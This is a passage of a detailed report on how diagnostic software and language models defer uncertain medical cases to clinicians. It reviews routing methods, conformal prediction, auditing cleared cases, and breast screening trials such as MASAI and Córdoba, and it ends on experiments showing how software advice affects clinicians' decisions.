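Learning to defer adds this comparison. Developers start with past cases that include the patient's data, the true diagnosis and a clinician's own decision. For each case, they assign one penalty to the decision the software would have made and another to the clinician's decision, adding an amount for the clinician's time. They then train a second program, often called a router, to predict both penalties from the patient's data. Each new case goes to the software or the clinician, whichever has the lower predicted penalty.

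Suppose the software gives each of two patients an 8% probability of disease. Its better option is not to treat, with an expected loss of 0.72 per patient. The router predicts that a radiologist's decision on the first scan would have an expected loss of 0.40, plus 0.10 for the radiologist's time, so it refers that case. The second scan is blurred, and the radiologist's expected loss is 0.70. Adding 0.10 for time makes 0.80, which is higher than the software's 0.72, so referring this scan would not be worth the radiologist's time, although the software is just as uncertain about it. Repeating the blurred scan might help more than either referring it or letting the software decide.

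*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, an early medical system of this kind developed mainly by researchers at Google and DeepMind. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in July 2023. CoDoC uses only the diagnostic software's score, so it can work with a commercial product whose inner workings are closed. It sorts past cases into four groups, according to whether the patient had the disease and whether the clinician was right, and estimates how the scores are distributed in each group. It then calculates whether the clinician or the software is likely to do better at each score, and refers cases at the scores where the clinician is. Because it measures clinicians' accuracy at each score, it does not need to assume that clinicians and the software make errors independently.

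Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 women screened in England between 2012 and 2015. In a simulation where CoDoC passed difficult cases to the usual two readers, recalls fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women, human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per case, and the number of cancers found stayed the same. The paper reports a 25% fall in false positives, but its specificities of 96.1% for double reading and 96.9% with CoDoC imply a fall of about a fifth.

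Its tuberculosis results are at least as useful to someone planning a referral scheme. Five commercial programs had read chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka to decide who needed a sputum test. For three of the programs, referring some X-rays to radiologists improved specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points without a meaningful loss of sensitivity. Referral did not help the two most accurate programs. The researchers then allowed the referral rule up to ten separate score ranges and tuned it on the same cases they used to test it, both of which favored the rule, but it still barely improved on either program alone. A hospital can run this check on its own past cases before it sets up a queue for clinicians. If the best possible rule is no more accurate than the software alone, referring cases by score will not make decisions more accurate, though the hospital may want a clinician's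 review for other reasons.

Later systems use more than one score and can choose among several people. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) lets its router choose a clinician who sees the software's advice, as well as the software alone or a clinician alone. The paper describes its study as the first test of learning to defer on real medical data with human annotations, although CoDoC had already learned from radiologists' recorded decisions.

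*MPD²-Router* (Zhan, 2026) applied the method to glaucoma, assigning a harm to each error and a cost to each reviewer. On 899 photographs of the eye, the software alone was right 75.5% of the time. Referring 43.7% of the photographs to human graders raised this to 96.0%. When training counted only clinical errors and left out the cost of reviewers' time, the software referred 96% of cases and was slightly less accurate than the full version, which referred about half. Zhan also found that routers can overload one person. A competing method sent 88% of its referrals to a single grader, while Zhan's sent 25% to its busiest grader.

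All these systems need clinicians' independent decisions on the same cases, but a successful scheme gradually stops producing them. Once the software clears low-scoring patients without a clinician, nobody records what a clinician would have decided about them. Sending a small random share of these patients to clinicians keeps the data up to date.

### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction approaches the problem differently. The software lists every answer it cannot rule out, and the hospital sets in advance how often the true answer may be missing from the list. The usual procedure has four steps:

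1. Choose the permitted rate of omissions, such as 5%.
2. Take past cases that the software did not train on, and record how much probability it gave to the true answer in each.
3. Find the cut-off that about 95% of these probabilities reach or exceed.
4. For a new patient, list every answer whose probability reaches the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 20%, the list for a patient with a 12% probability of cancer contains only "no cancer", and the software can clear her. If her probability is 30%, the list contains both "cancer" and "no cancer", and the software refers her. At 85%, the list contains only "cancer".

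If new patients resemble the past ones, then with a small correction for the number of past cases, the true answer will be on the list at least 95% of the time, even if the software's probabilities are badly calibrated. This guarantee covers all patients together, so software can meet it while missing every cancer. If 8 in 1,000 women have cancer, software that always answers "no cancer" includes the true answer for 99.2% of them.

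A screening programme should therefore set the cut-off for "cancer" using only past patients who had cancer. The software will then leave cancer off the list for no more than 5% of women who have it. Lowering this limit to 1% requires at least 99 past cancers, or about 12,400 mammograms at 8 cancers per 1,000. Conformal prediction does not measure whether the clinician who receives an uncertain case will judge it better than the software, so the hospital has to check that separately.

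### Language models that decide, ask or defer

A language model can also ask for more information before it decides or refers a case. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested how three models used this option. The models saw 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the evidence about each of 50 synthetic patients, for a total of 200 situations. In each situation, the model could give a diagnosis, request one more piece of evidence or pass the case to a clinician. The models were versions of Qwen, Gemini and GPT, all weaker than the best now available.

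In 137 of the 200 situations, at least two models chose different actions. They still disagreed in 37 of the 50 situations where they had all the evidence. In half of those 50, Qwen asked for more information, although none was left. Qwen had not been told that there was no more, but a doctor in the same position would have been waiting for a test result that did not exist.

The extra options did not make Qwen safer overall. Yang and Wu compared Qwen with these options to a version that could only decide or abstain. The options led to a correct diagnosis or a referral in 14 of the 32 cases that the simpler version had misdiagnosed, but they also lost 43 of its 105 correct diagnoses, and the overall rate of wrong diagnoses hardly changed. Qwen's questions were not clearly useful either. It reached a correct diagnosis after 44% of the questions it chose and 38% of questions picked at random,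 a difference that could be due to chance. The data do not identify the patients a clinician should have taken, so they do not show which model referred best. They do show that the choice of model can change who gets referred.

In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had a language model recommend drugs for children with epilepsy in Uganda, using instructions it had built up from the records of 50 local patients. They measured confidence by running several successive versions of these instructions and checking how far the recommendations agreed, rather than letting the model choose which cases to refer. In one group of patients, the model's first choice matched the doctor's prescription 75% of the time, rising to 95% for the most confident half of cases and 99% for the top quarter. In a second group, the figures were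 70%, 90% and 96%.

Agreement with the doctor's prescription rises steadily with the system's confidence, which is the pattern a referral range needs. But a match does not prove that the drug was the best one, and local prescriptions partly reflect what is affordable or in stock. Rajesh and colleagues say the system is not ready to prescribe alone. Before anyone uses it, they want cut-offs chosen in advance on separate data, checks for drift, audit logs and a clinician's oversight of every recommendation.

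In an emergency, software may defer by waiting for more evidence rather than by calling a clinician. In *DoC*, Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026) trained a small model to follow a conversation between ambulance staff and a patient and either name a diagnosis or wait. On 60 simulated emergencies, the first diagnosis was right 77% of the time for the trained model, 83% for Claude Opus 5 and 75% for GPT-6 Sol. Each model made the wrong choice in between a fifth and a quarter of its decisions, either waiting when its best guess was right or giving a wrong diagnosis. One clinician, who could see the correct diagnoses, reviewed one set of the trained model's runs and rated 35 of the 60 helpful and 20 harmful. This was one person's opinion, but a third is a high proportion of harmful runs for a tool meant to assist in emergencies.

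A language model's probabilities apply to the words it writes, which makes them a poor guide to whether a diagnosis is right. Tang and Chen instead trained a medical model to assign probabilities to a fixed list of answers. Its calibration error was lower than that of a model that wrote its answers as text, by up to a factor of ten, and its accuracy was similar on most tasks. The two models were also trained differently, so the fixed list may not account for all of the improvement.

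### Testing the range on past cases

Before a scheme goes live, the hospital can test it on past cases with known outcomes. It runs the software on each case, applies the range and counts the cases that would have gone to clinicians. It uses the clinician's original decision for those cases and the software's decision for the rest. Comparing these decisions with the true diagnoses gives the expected number of missed cases and needless treatments.

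Suitable records need to include each clinician's separate decision. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) uses a public collection from Stockholm that has two radiologists' individual recall decisions and their joint decision. The collection includes 873 women with biopsy-confirmed cancer and 7,850 without cancer. About 10% of these women have cancer, roughly twelve times the share at Johns Hopkins, so anyone using the collection to check calibration or estimate workload must first weight the cases to match a normal screening population.

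The replay should count how many cases the software keeps and how many of those it gets wrong. *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?* (2026) replayed past ultrasound scans with a fixed confidence cut-off. As intended, the cut-off sent a larger share of malignant cases than of benign ones for review, but 46 malignant cases that one version of the software had called benign never reached a reviewer.

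The hospital should choose the range on one set of cases and test it on another. Otherwise the result will look too good, as it probably did for the emergency admissions policy that researchers picked from 2,187 candidates. Follow-up also has to be long enough for missed disease to appear. The English mammography data behind CoDoC include cancers found up to 39 months after the scan. Even a careful replay assumes that clinicians would make the same decisions as before, but knowing that the software has referred a case to them may change how they read it.

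### Errors outside the range

The most dangerous errors are confident ones. If the software gives a woman with cancer a probability of 0.5%, her case falls below all the ranges calculated above, and widening the range to include her would bring in many healthy women. Some systems therefore also refer patients who look unusual. Zhu (2026), in *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis*, warns that unusualness is the wrong measure. An unusual scan can be easy to read and a familiar-looking one hard, so such a system interrupts clinicians needlessly and still misses confident errors. Fixed rules can help when the hospital already knows of a weakness in the software, such as a rule that sends every woman with earlier breast surgery to a radiologist, whatever her score.

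Calibration can also drift after the hospital has checked it. Suppose a disease becomes twice as common among the patients tested, while the scans of sick and healthy people look the same as before. A patient the software gives a 2% probability of disease now has a risk of about 4%. She belongs in the 80% reviewer's range, but the software still clears her. A new scanner or a software update can have similar effects.

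A rise in the referral rate can be a sign that the software has become less accurate. Zhan's glaucoma software was right for 88% of photographs from the collection on which it had trained, but for only 49% of those from another. The router referred 25% of the first set and 80% of the second. With referral, accuracy on the second set was 93%, but this figure relies on generated labels because no real graders' decisions were available for those photographs. A clinic that had staffed its review queue for 25% would have been overwhelmed. A sudden rise in referrals is therefore a reason to stop and investigate. A steady rate is weaker evidence that the software is working well, because software can become less accurate without becoming less confident.

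Software can be well calibrated overall and still refer some groups of patients too rarely. Suppose it gives 1,000 patients a 2% probability of disease, and 20 of them have it. If 900 of these patients have a true risk of 1.6% and the other 100 have a true risk of 6%, the average is still about 2%. The software clears all 1,000, although a clinician should have reviewed the smaller group. To find such groups, the hospital has to check calibration separately by age, sex, ethnicity, equipment and medical history, where it has enough patients to do so.

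A learned rule can correct part of the problem without data on patients' groups. In the English data, the software raised significantly more false alarms than the radiologists did among women over 70. CoDoC was not given the women's ages, but it referred more of this group because more of them had scores at which radiologists did better. These extra referrals recovered much of the lost accuracy, though the result was no better than the radiologists alone. A rule based only on the score cannot separate two patients who have the same score but different risks.

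### Auditing the cases that software clears

When the software is confident but wrong, the case never reaches the review queue, so the hospital has to look for these errors among the cases the software has cleared. It takes a random sample of those cases and checks whether each patient was free of the disease.

Suppose a sample of 3,000 cases contains no missed case. If the true miss rate were r, the chance of this result would be (1 − r)^3000. That chance falls to 5% when r is about 0.1%, so the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 0.1%. When a sample contains no missed cases, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives approximately this upper bound. If the sample of 3,000 contains one miss, the bound is 0.16%, and with two it is 0.21%.

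A miss rate of 0.1% may still be too high, because it is a share of cleared patients, not of patients with the disease. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women, of whom 80 have cancer, and the software clears 7,000. A miss rate of 0.1% means 7 missed cancers, or almost 9% of the 80. The hospital should therefore decide how many missed cancers it can accept before choosing the sample size. Showing that the rate is below 0.02% would take about 15,000 cleared cases without a miss.

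The upper bound also depends on how the auditors identify missed cancers. If a radiologist rereads the 3,000 scans and would notice 80% of the missed cancers, the bound rises to about 0.125%. If the radiologist tends to make the same mistakes as the software and would notice only 40% of the missed cancers, it rises to 0.25%. Matching cleared patients to a cancer registry is more reliable, but it can take years. A hospital can do both, rereading scans for an early warning and using the registry for the final count.

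The figure for the whole sample does not apply to each group within it. If 300 of the 3,000 patients belong to a minority and none was missed, the upper bound for that minority is 1%, ten times the figure for the whole sample. The hospital can take a larger sample from small groups and from patients just below the lower limit of the range, where misses are most likely. It then has to weight the results to get an overall rate.

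A hospital can act on an audit more easily if it has agreed beforehand what result would stop the scheme. Suppose it accepts a miss rate of 0.05%, or an average of 1.5 misses in 3,000 cases. If the software meets that standard, fewer than 2% of audits of that size will have five or more misses. Five misses would therefore be a good reason to send all cases back to clinicians until someone has found the cause.

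## Trials in which software settles the clear cases

The strongest evidence on dividing cases between software and clinicians comes from breast cancer screening. Two large trials used the same program, Transpara version 1.7, in different ways. In the Swedish MASAI trial, the program's score determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram, so a radiologist still saw every one. In a trial of partially autonomous reading in Córdoba, Spain, the software cleared low-scoring women without a radiologist. In both trials, radiologists did much less reading and screening found more cancers. In Córdoba, where the figures for the two groups of mammograms can be separated, the additional cancers came from those that radiologists still read, while automatic clearance missed a few cancers.

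### MASAI: one radiologist or two

MASAI randomly assigned women at four screening sites in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or to reading with software. In the software group, one radiologist read mammograms the software scored 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, they could turn on marks over suspicious areas after reading the images without them. They had instructions to recall women in roughly the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

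The results come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years.

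| | With software | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost no change in false positives. The trial's main aim was to check that the software group would not have over 20% more interval cancers. The result met that limit, with a ratio between the groups of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The Lancet's press text, carried in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), calls this a 12% reduction, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

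The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because screening found 76 more cancers in the software group, yet that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all 76 would otherwise have been found within two years, interval cancers should have fallen much more. Chance may explain part of the gap, but many of these cancers would probably have surfaced later, for example at the next screening, or never. Finding a cancer early helps a woman if it would have surfaced later, but exposes her to needless treatment if it never would have.

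The types of cancer are mostly reassuring. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, mainly small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, and none of that increase was in the low-grade form that is least likely to become dangerous. However, the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade. The trial also covered only one screening round, so it cannot show whether the next round finds fewer cancers as a result (AJMC, *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening*, 2026).

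### Borderline mammograms in MASAI

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), an earlier safety analysis, gives results by the software's score for the first 39,996 women in the software group. The table leaves out 306 women whose mammograms the software could not score.

| Score | Radiologists | Women | Recalled | Cancers found | Share of recalled women with cancer |
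|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 259 (0.9%) | 6 | 2% |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 181 (2.8%) | 30 | 17% |
| 10, below the top group | Two | 2,385 | 227 (9.5%) | 72 | 32% |
| Top group (about 1%) | Two | 490 | 189 (38.6%) | 136 | 72% |

The MASAI trial called scores of 8 and 9 "intermediate" and had one radiologist read each scan in this range. The radiologists recalled fewer than 3 in 100 of these women. Two radiologists read each of the highest-scoring scans, which included most of the cancers. A programme that copies MASAI will therefore give women with intermediate scores less human attention than double reading would, although the one radiologist can use the software's marks.

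Women with high scores were not clear cases either. Over the whole trial, radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women in the top group, despite the instruction to recall them unless the alarm was obviously false. Had the software recalled all 655 automatically, about 400 more women would have come back for tests, raising total recalls by 36%. Some partially autonomous schemes recall women automatically above a certain score, and this result suggests they would need a very high cut-off.

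Radiologists could ask for a consensus meeting, in which two of them reassess a mammogram and decide together. How often they did so is the best indication of how many cases they found difficult. They asked for a meeting for 3.8% of women in the software group and 3.7% in the other. Lång and colleagues had worried that the rate would rise, because radiologists might want to discuss the software's marks or feel anxious about reading alone, but it stayed about the same. The software removed routine readings and left about as many hard cases as before. Because total readings fell by 44%, the meetings rose from under 4% of the radiologists' readings to almost 7%.

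Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that the lower workload frees time for complex cases. That is plausible, but Lång and colleagues only estimated the time saved, at 4.6 months of one radiologist's work for the first 80,000 women, assuming 50 readings an hour. It is unknown whether radiologists spent any of that time on difficult mammograms.

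MASAI also cannot show how many of the 76 additional cancers were in borderline mammograms, because the software never scored the mammograms in the comparison group. Three things changed at once for the radiologists: they often lost a second reader, they saw the software's marks on the image, and they knew its score. An earlier review cited by Lång and colleagues found that a second reader detects another 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women, so cutting second readers should by itself have lowered detection. The marks and scores presumably more than made up for this. The researchers showed radiologists the scores hoping to make them less inclined to recall low-scoring women and more alert with high-scoring ones.

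### Córdoba: clearing women without a radiologist

Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, compared two ways of reading the same examinations from 31,301 women. Every examination had a standard double reading without software. Separately, software classed examinations that it scored 7 or lower as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with its help.

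The software cleared 19,917 examinations and referred 11,384, according to OncoDaily's article of the same title. Readings fell by 63.6%, from 62,602 to 22,768. Cancers found rose from 198 to 228, or from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. The recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, a relative increase of 14.8%, which exceeded the trial's limit of 5%.

A programme could still reasonably accept that result. The percentages imply about 190 more false positives for 30 more cancers found, or six to seven for each additional cancer. By the threshold formula, this is worthwhile if missing a cancer is at least seven times as bad as a needless recall. This assumes that finding these cancers helped the women, which is less certain for in situ cancers, whose detection rose by 35%.

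The paired design separates the effect of clearing examinations from the effect of helping radiologists with the rest. Automatic clearance saved 39,834 readings but missed 11 cancers that standard reading found. Assisted reading of the referred examinations found 54 cancers that standard reading missed, and missed 13 that standard reading found because the two radiologists did not recall the women. Ordinary disagreement between pairs of radiologists accounts for some of the 54 and some of the 13, but it would not explain why the gains were four times the losses.

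The software's manufacturer compares the figures differently. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) compares 11 cancers missed with the software to 54 missed without it. The 11 include only cancers in examinations the software cleared, so the fair comparison is 24 to 54. The same page also reports that in 91% of the 11 cleared cancers, only one of the two standard readers had noticed anything, so the software was clearing cases that were borderline for human readers.

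Nine of the 11 missed cancers were in examinations by tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a layered picture of the breast. The reported workload figures imply that the software cleared about 10,800 ordinary mammograms and 9,100 tomosynthesis examinations. It therefore missed roughly 0.2 known cancers per 1,000 cleared mammograms and 1.0 per 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis examinations. The rate for ordinary mammograms matches the one in MASAI, where single radiologists found 0.2 cancers per 1,000 women with the same scores. These rates rest on very few cancers, and tomosynthesis may have let the radiologists see more of what the software missed. A hospital that uses both techniques should still audit them separately. Detection and recall rates rose with ordinary mammography and were stable with tomosynthesis.

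Eleven is also a minimum, since it counts only cancers that a radiologist spotted in the standard reading. Every woman received both kinds of reading, so a later interval cancer would count as missed by both, and the trial cannot compare interval cancers as MASAI did.

How often radiologists recall women in a referral range depends heavily on local practice. In Córdoba they recalled about 15% of women who scored 8 to 10, compared with 6% in MASAI. The Spanish programme also recalled more than twice as many women as MASAI under standard reading.

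### Reviewing cases that only the software flagged

Software can also find borderline cases among those that clinicians have already cleared. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this in the GEMINI study, which included 10,889 women in the Aberdeen area. Two readers assessed each mammogram without seeing the software's result, and a third settled disagreements. If the readers decided against recall but the software, Mia, recommended it, two or three senior readers re-examined the mammogram with the suspicious areas outlined.

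This happened for 1,345 women, or 12.4%. The senior readers recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 found by routine reading. A third reader had already reviewed four of the 11 cases and decided against recall. In the other seven, evidently neither of the first two readers had seen enough to recall the woman.

The senior readers dismissed 96% of the software's alarms, and about 90% of reviews took a minute or less. Just over half of the dismissals were because earlier mammograms showed no notable change, and another 30% were because the marked area looked benign. Checking earlier mammograms made referral worthwhile, because Mia did not take them into account. Skipping the quick reviews would not always have been safe, because three of the 11 cancers came from reviews that lasted 30 seconds or less.

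A stricter cut-off would have sent 896 women for review instead of 1,345 and would still have found 10 of the 11 cancers. The other 449 reviews led to 10 recalls and found one cancer. A programme might consider the extra reviews worthwhile if it has enough senior readers, but perhaps not if it has a backlog.

GEMINI also estimated what would happen if software replaced the second reader whenever it and the first reader both saw no reason for recall. In this simulation, readings fell by 37% and recalls by 12%, and no cancer that routine reading had found was missed. The live review found 11 additional cancers but required 6% more readings and 11% more recalls. Combining the two approaches would find all 11 additional cancers with about the same number of recalls as usual. It would also reduce readings by 31% if one person reviewed each flagged case, 25% if two did, and 19% if three did.

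A much larger German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), supports the same conclusion. It followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software, Vara MG, tagged over half of all mammograms as normal. It also raised an alert if a radiologist had marked a mammogram as unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious. Radiologists could choose for each mammogram whether to use the software. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the detection rate was 17.6% higher with the software than without it (6.7 versus 5.7 cancers per 1,000 women), and the recall rate was similar.

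Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted just under half (1,077). The accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about one for every 11 alerts shown, compared with one for every 122 reviews in GEMINI. The German alerts came before the radiologists had reached a joint decision, so a second radiologist might have found some of these cancers anyway.

Radiologists who worked with the software recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms it had tagged as normal and found 20 cancers, or about one for every 95 recalls. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if nobody had read the normal-tagged mammograms, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without software, and recalls would have been 15% lower. Most of the gain in detection therefore did not depend on radiologists reading the clear cases. However, the study was not randomised, and some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes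 the software.

### Comparing ways to divide the work

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies with about 1.03 million examinations. Overall, software did not change detection or recalls, but the results varied with the workflow. In the table, 1.00 means no difference from usual reading, and the ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

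| Role of the software | Cancers detected | Recalls | Initial readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts cases or clears some alone | 1.02 (0.98–1.07) | 0.89 (0.82–0.96) | 19–63% fewer |
| Replaces one of two radiologists | 0.98 (0.92–1.05) | 1.12 (0.90–1.39) | 23–50% fewer |
| Only marks suspicious areas | 1.31 (0.90–1.91) | 0.97 (0.72–1.31) | No change |

The 11% fall in recalls, which helps make sorting look like the best option here, may not appear in practice. Four of the five sorting studies were simulations based on radiologists' past decisions. When simulated software clears a woman whom a radiologist had recalled, the recall disappears, and the radiologists' decisions about everyone else stay the same. In practice, radiologists see the software's marks and know that the remaining cases carry a higher risk, which may change their decisions. MASAI was the only live trial among the five,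 and its recall rate rose by 8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The Córdoba trial, which came too late for the analysis, had a larger increase. The simulations also set their cut-offs to preserve detection, which helps explain why their detection results were so similar.

Replacing one of two radiologists with software can create new borderline cases, because another radiologist has to settle each disagreement between the software and the remaining reader. In an Australian simulation, the number of mammograms needing arbitration rose fourfold, adding 15 for every 100 women screened. A stricter cut-off reduced the increase to 5 per 100. But in a live Swedish study, arbitration fell by 21%. A programme considering replacing a reader should estimate the number of disagreements at its chosen cut-off before counting the readings saved.

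Little of this evidence comes from trials with strong designs. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies published up to the end of 2025, but could pool detection rates from only three randomised or paired prospective trials. On average, these trials found 13% more cancers with software (confidence interval from 17% fewer to 55% more). The review supports using software as a second reader or to sort cases, but not to replace the radiologist. It also found that the accuracy of software working alone varied too much between studies for a new programme to rely on the average.

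### Problems in live use

Several of the difficulties in these studies had little to do with reading mammograms. In GEMINI, a coding error in an old IT system kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching the software. Mia could not read another 1,260 examinations, about one in ten of those it received, because they fell outside its intended use. Any scheme needs a default for such cases, such as the standard double reading that women without a score received in MASAI.

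Cut-offs did not always transfer well to live use. Mia's manufacturer recommended recalibrating it before GEMINI began, but the hospital had no time and used cut-offs from its older data. Mia then recommended recall for 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier data, possibly because the mammography machines had received a software update. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* also reports that the threshold for Google's system needed recalibration when the system ran in the background at 12 British screening sites.

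Clearing women without a radiologist removes some other safeguards. In MASAI, 169 of the 1,110 recalls in the software group were for symptoms women had reported, such as a lump. A low score cannot rule out a lump that does not show on the image, so a partially autonomous programme has to ask about symptoms and send women who report them to a clinician whatever their score. Radiologists also notice when an image is too poor to read. Elías-Cabot and colleagues want automated image-quality checks and continuous monitoring of the software before any programme adopts their workflow, as quoted in Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*.

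A programme that copied the Córdoba trial would also be using the software outside its approved purpose. ScreenPoint Medical states that neither its US clearance nor its current European certificate covers autonomous use, and that clinicians should not base decisions about patients solely on Transpara's analysis. The MASAI workflow avoids this problem because a radiologist makes every decision. In the Lancet press text that ecancer carried, Gommers said that the MASAI trial does not support replacing health professionals, since at least one radiologist still has to read each mammogram.

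## How software advice changes a clinician's judgement in uncertain cases

The screening trials changed several things at once, so they cannot isolate how the software's advice affected radiologists' judgement. Experiments can, because researchers control who sees the advice and how often it is right. In most experiments, clinicians became more accurate when the advice was correct and less accurate when it was wrong. In one large experiment, radiologists did worse with the software's predictions than without them when the software was uncertain, meaning its predictions fell in the middle of the scale. Hiding such predictions is not a complete solution, because hospital clinicians in another study missed more treatments when they saw a message that the software was abstaining.

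### Advice from software that beat most radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave 227 professional radiologists chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the paper's four authors, also proposed separate roles for software and radiologists.

The radiologists read some X-rays with no other information, some with the patient's history, some with the software's predictions and some with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The software, an academic program from 2019 called CheXpert, used only the X-ray and gave a probability for each possible finding. The radiologists gave their own probabilities on a slider and decided whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Most of these findings have no definitive test, so the researchers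 took the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer.

The main results cover two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. The software was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, and the best possible combination of its prediction with a radiologist's own reading would have reached 0.88. The radiologists therefore had some useful information that the software lacked. The patient's history brought the radiologists' probabilities 4% closer to the specialists' answer.

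The software's predictions brought no significant improvement on average, although the gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the software's shrank by 18%. The radiologists also took about 4% longer.

This average combines two opposite effects. The software's prediction made radiologists more accurate when it put the probability of a finding close to zero, but less accurate, with more wrong decisions, when it fell in the middle of the range. The advice also helped radiologists who were unsure after their own reading, but hurt those who were already confident that a finding was absent. More evidence does not, on average, make someone who weighs it correctly less accurate, so the radiologists must have combined the software's prediction with their own reading badly.

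### Two mistakes in combining the evidence

The researchers described how radiologists combined the readings with a formula based on odds, the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A probability of 25%, for example, means odds of 1 to 3. In the version that fitted best,

log(final odds) = 0.88 × log(odds from own reading) + 0.26 × log(change in odds from the software's prediction).

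A radiologist who used the software correctly would give both terms a weight of 1 and count only what the software adds to their own reading. The weight of 0.26 means radiologists gave the software too little influence, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. Radiologists who make only this mistake adjust their judgement in the right direction but not far enough, so they lose some of the benefit of good advice without deciding worse than they would have on their own.

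The harm comes from the other mistake, which is that radiologists treated the software's prediction as independent evidence, although both readings came largely from the same image. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain finding, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and raises the probability to 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, so the shadow has tripled the odds. The software analyses the same shadow and also gives 25%. If it has detected nothing else, the radiologist has learned nothing new and should stay at 25%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as separate evidence triples the odds again and reaches 50%. With the weights from the experiment, the result is 34%.

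Judging by their choices, the radiologists considered a missed finding about twice as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold for ordering follow-up at a probability of 33%. In this example, the radiologist would order follow-up only because they had counted the same shadow twice.

The experiment similarly showed that when the software's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities on average than those who did not. Using the prediction correctly would have lowered their estimates.

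### Why the researchers would rarely combine the two

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each X-ray, given the software's prediction and a cost of $10 for a radiologist's reading. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the software should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide more cases, up to 51%, most of them without seeing the prediction. The most accurate division of cases led to better decisions than having radiologists read every X-ray unaided, and saved about $4.90 per case.

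Assisted reading was rarely the best option. When the software was confident that a finding was absent, it was more accurate alone than a radiologist who had its advice, and the advice saved no time. When the software was uncertain, radiologists did better without its advice. If these radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, though, assisted reading would have been best for many more cases.

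The specialists' opinion may sometimes be wrong, but the results held when the researchers defined the correct answer in other ways. CheXpert is also an old program that gives little more than a probability, and the radiologists saw only 50 examples of its output before they began. Newer software that explains its findings could affect radiologists differently.

### What happens when the software abstains

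Under this division, a radiologist decides many of the uncertain cases alone. Simulations of deferral algorithms usually assume that clinicians make the same decision whether or not they know the software referred the case to them. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states.

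In an online survey, each clinician decided how to treat nine patients drawn from 45 real cases of acute respiratory failure. This condition often results from pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient can have any combination of the three, so for each case the clinician decided separately about antibiotics, diuretics and steroids.

The clinicians decided the first three cases alone. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all the software's predictions. For the remaining 134, a message that the model "defers to you" replaced some of the predictions. The table covers the conditions whose predictions the researchers chose to withhold from this second group. About 89% of those predictions were wrong.

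| | No software | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
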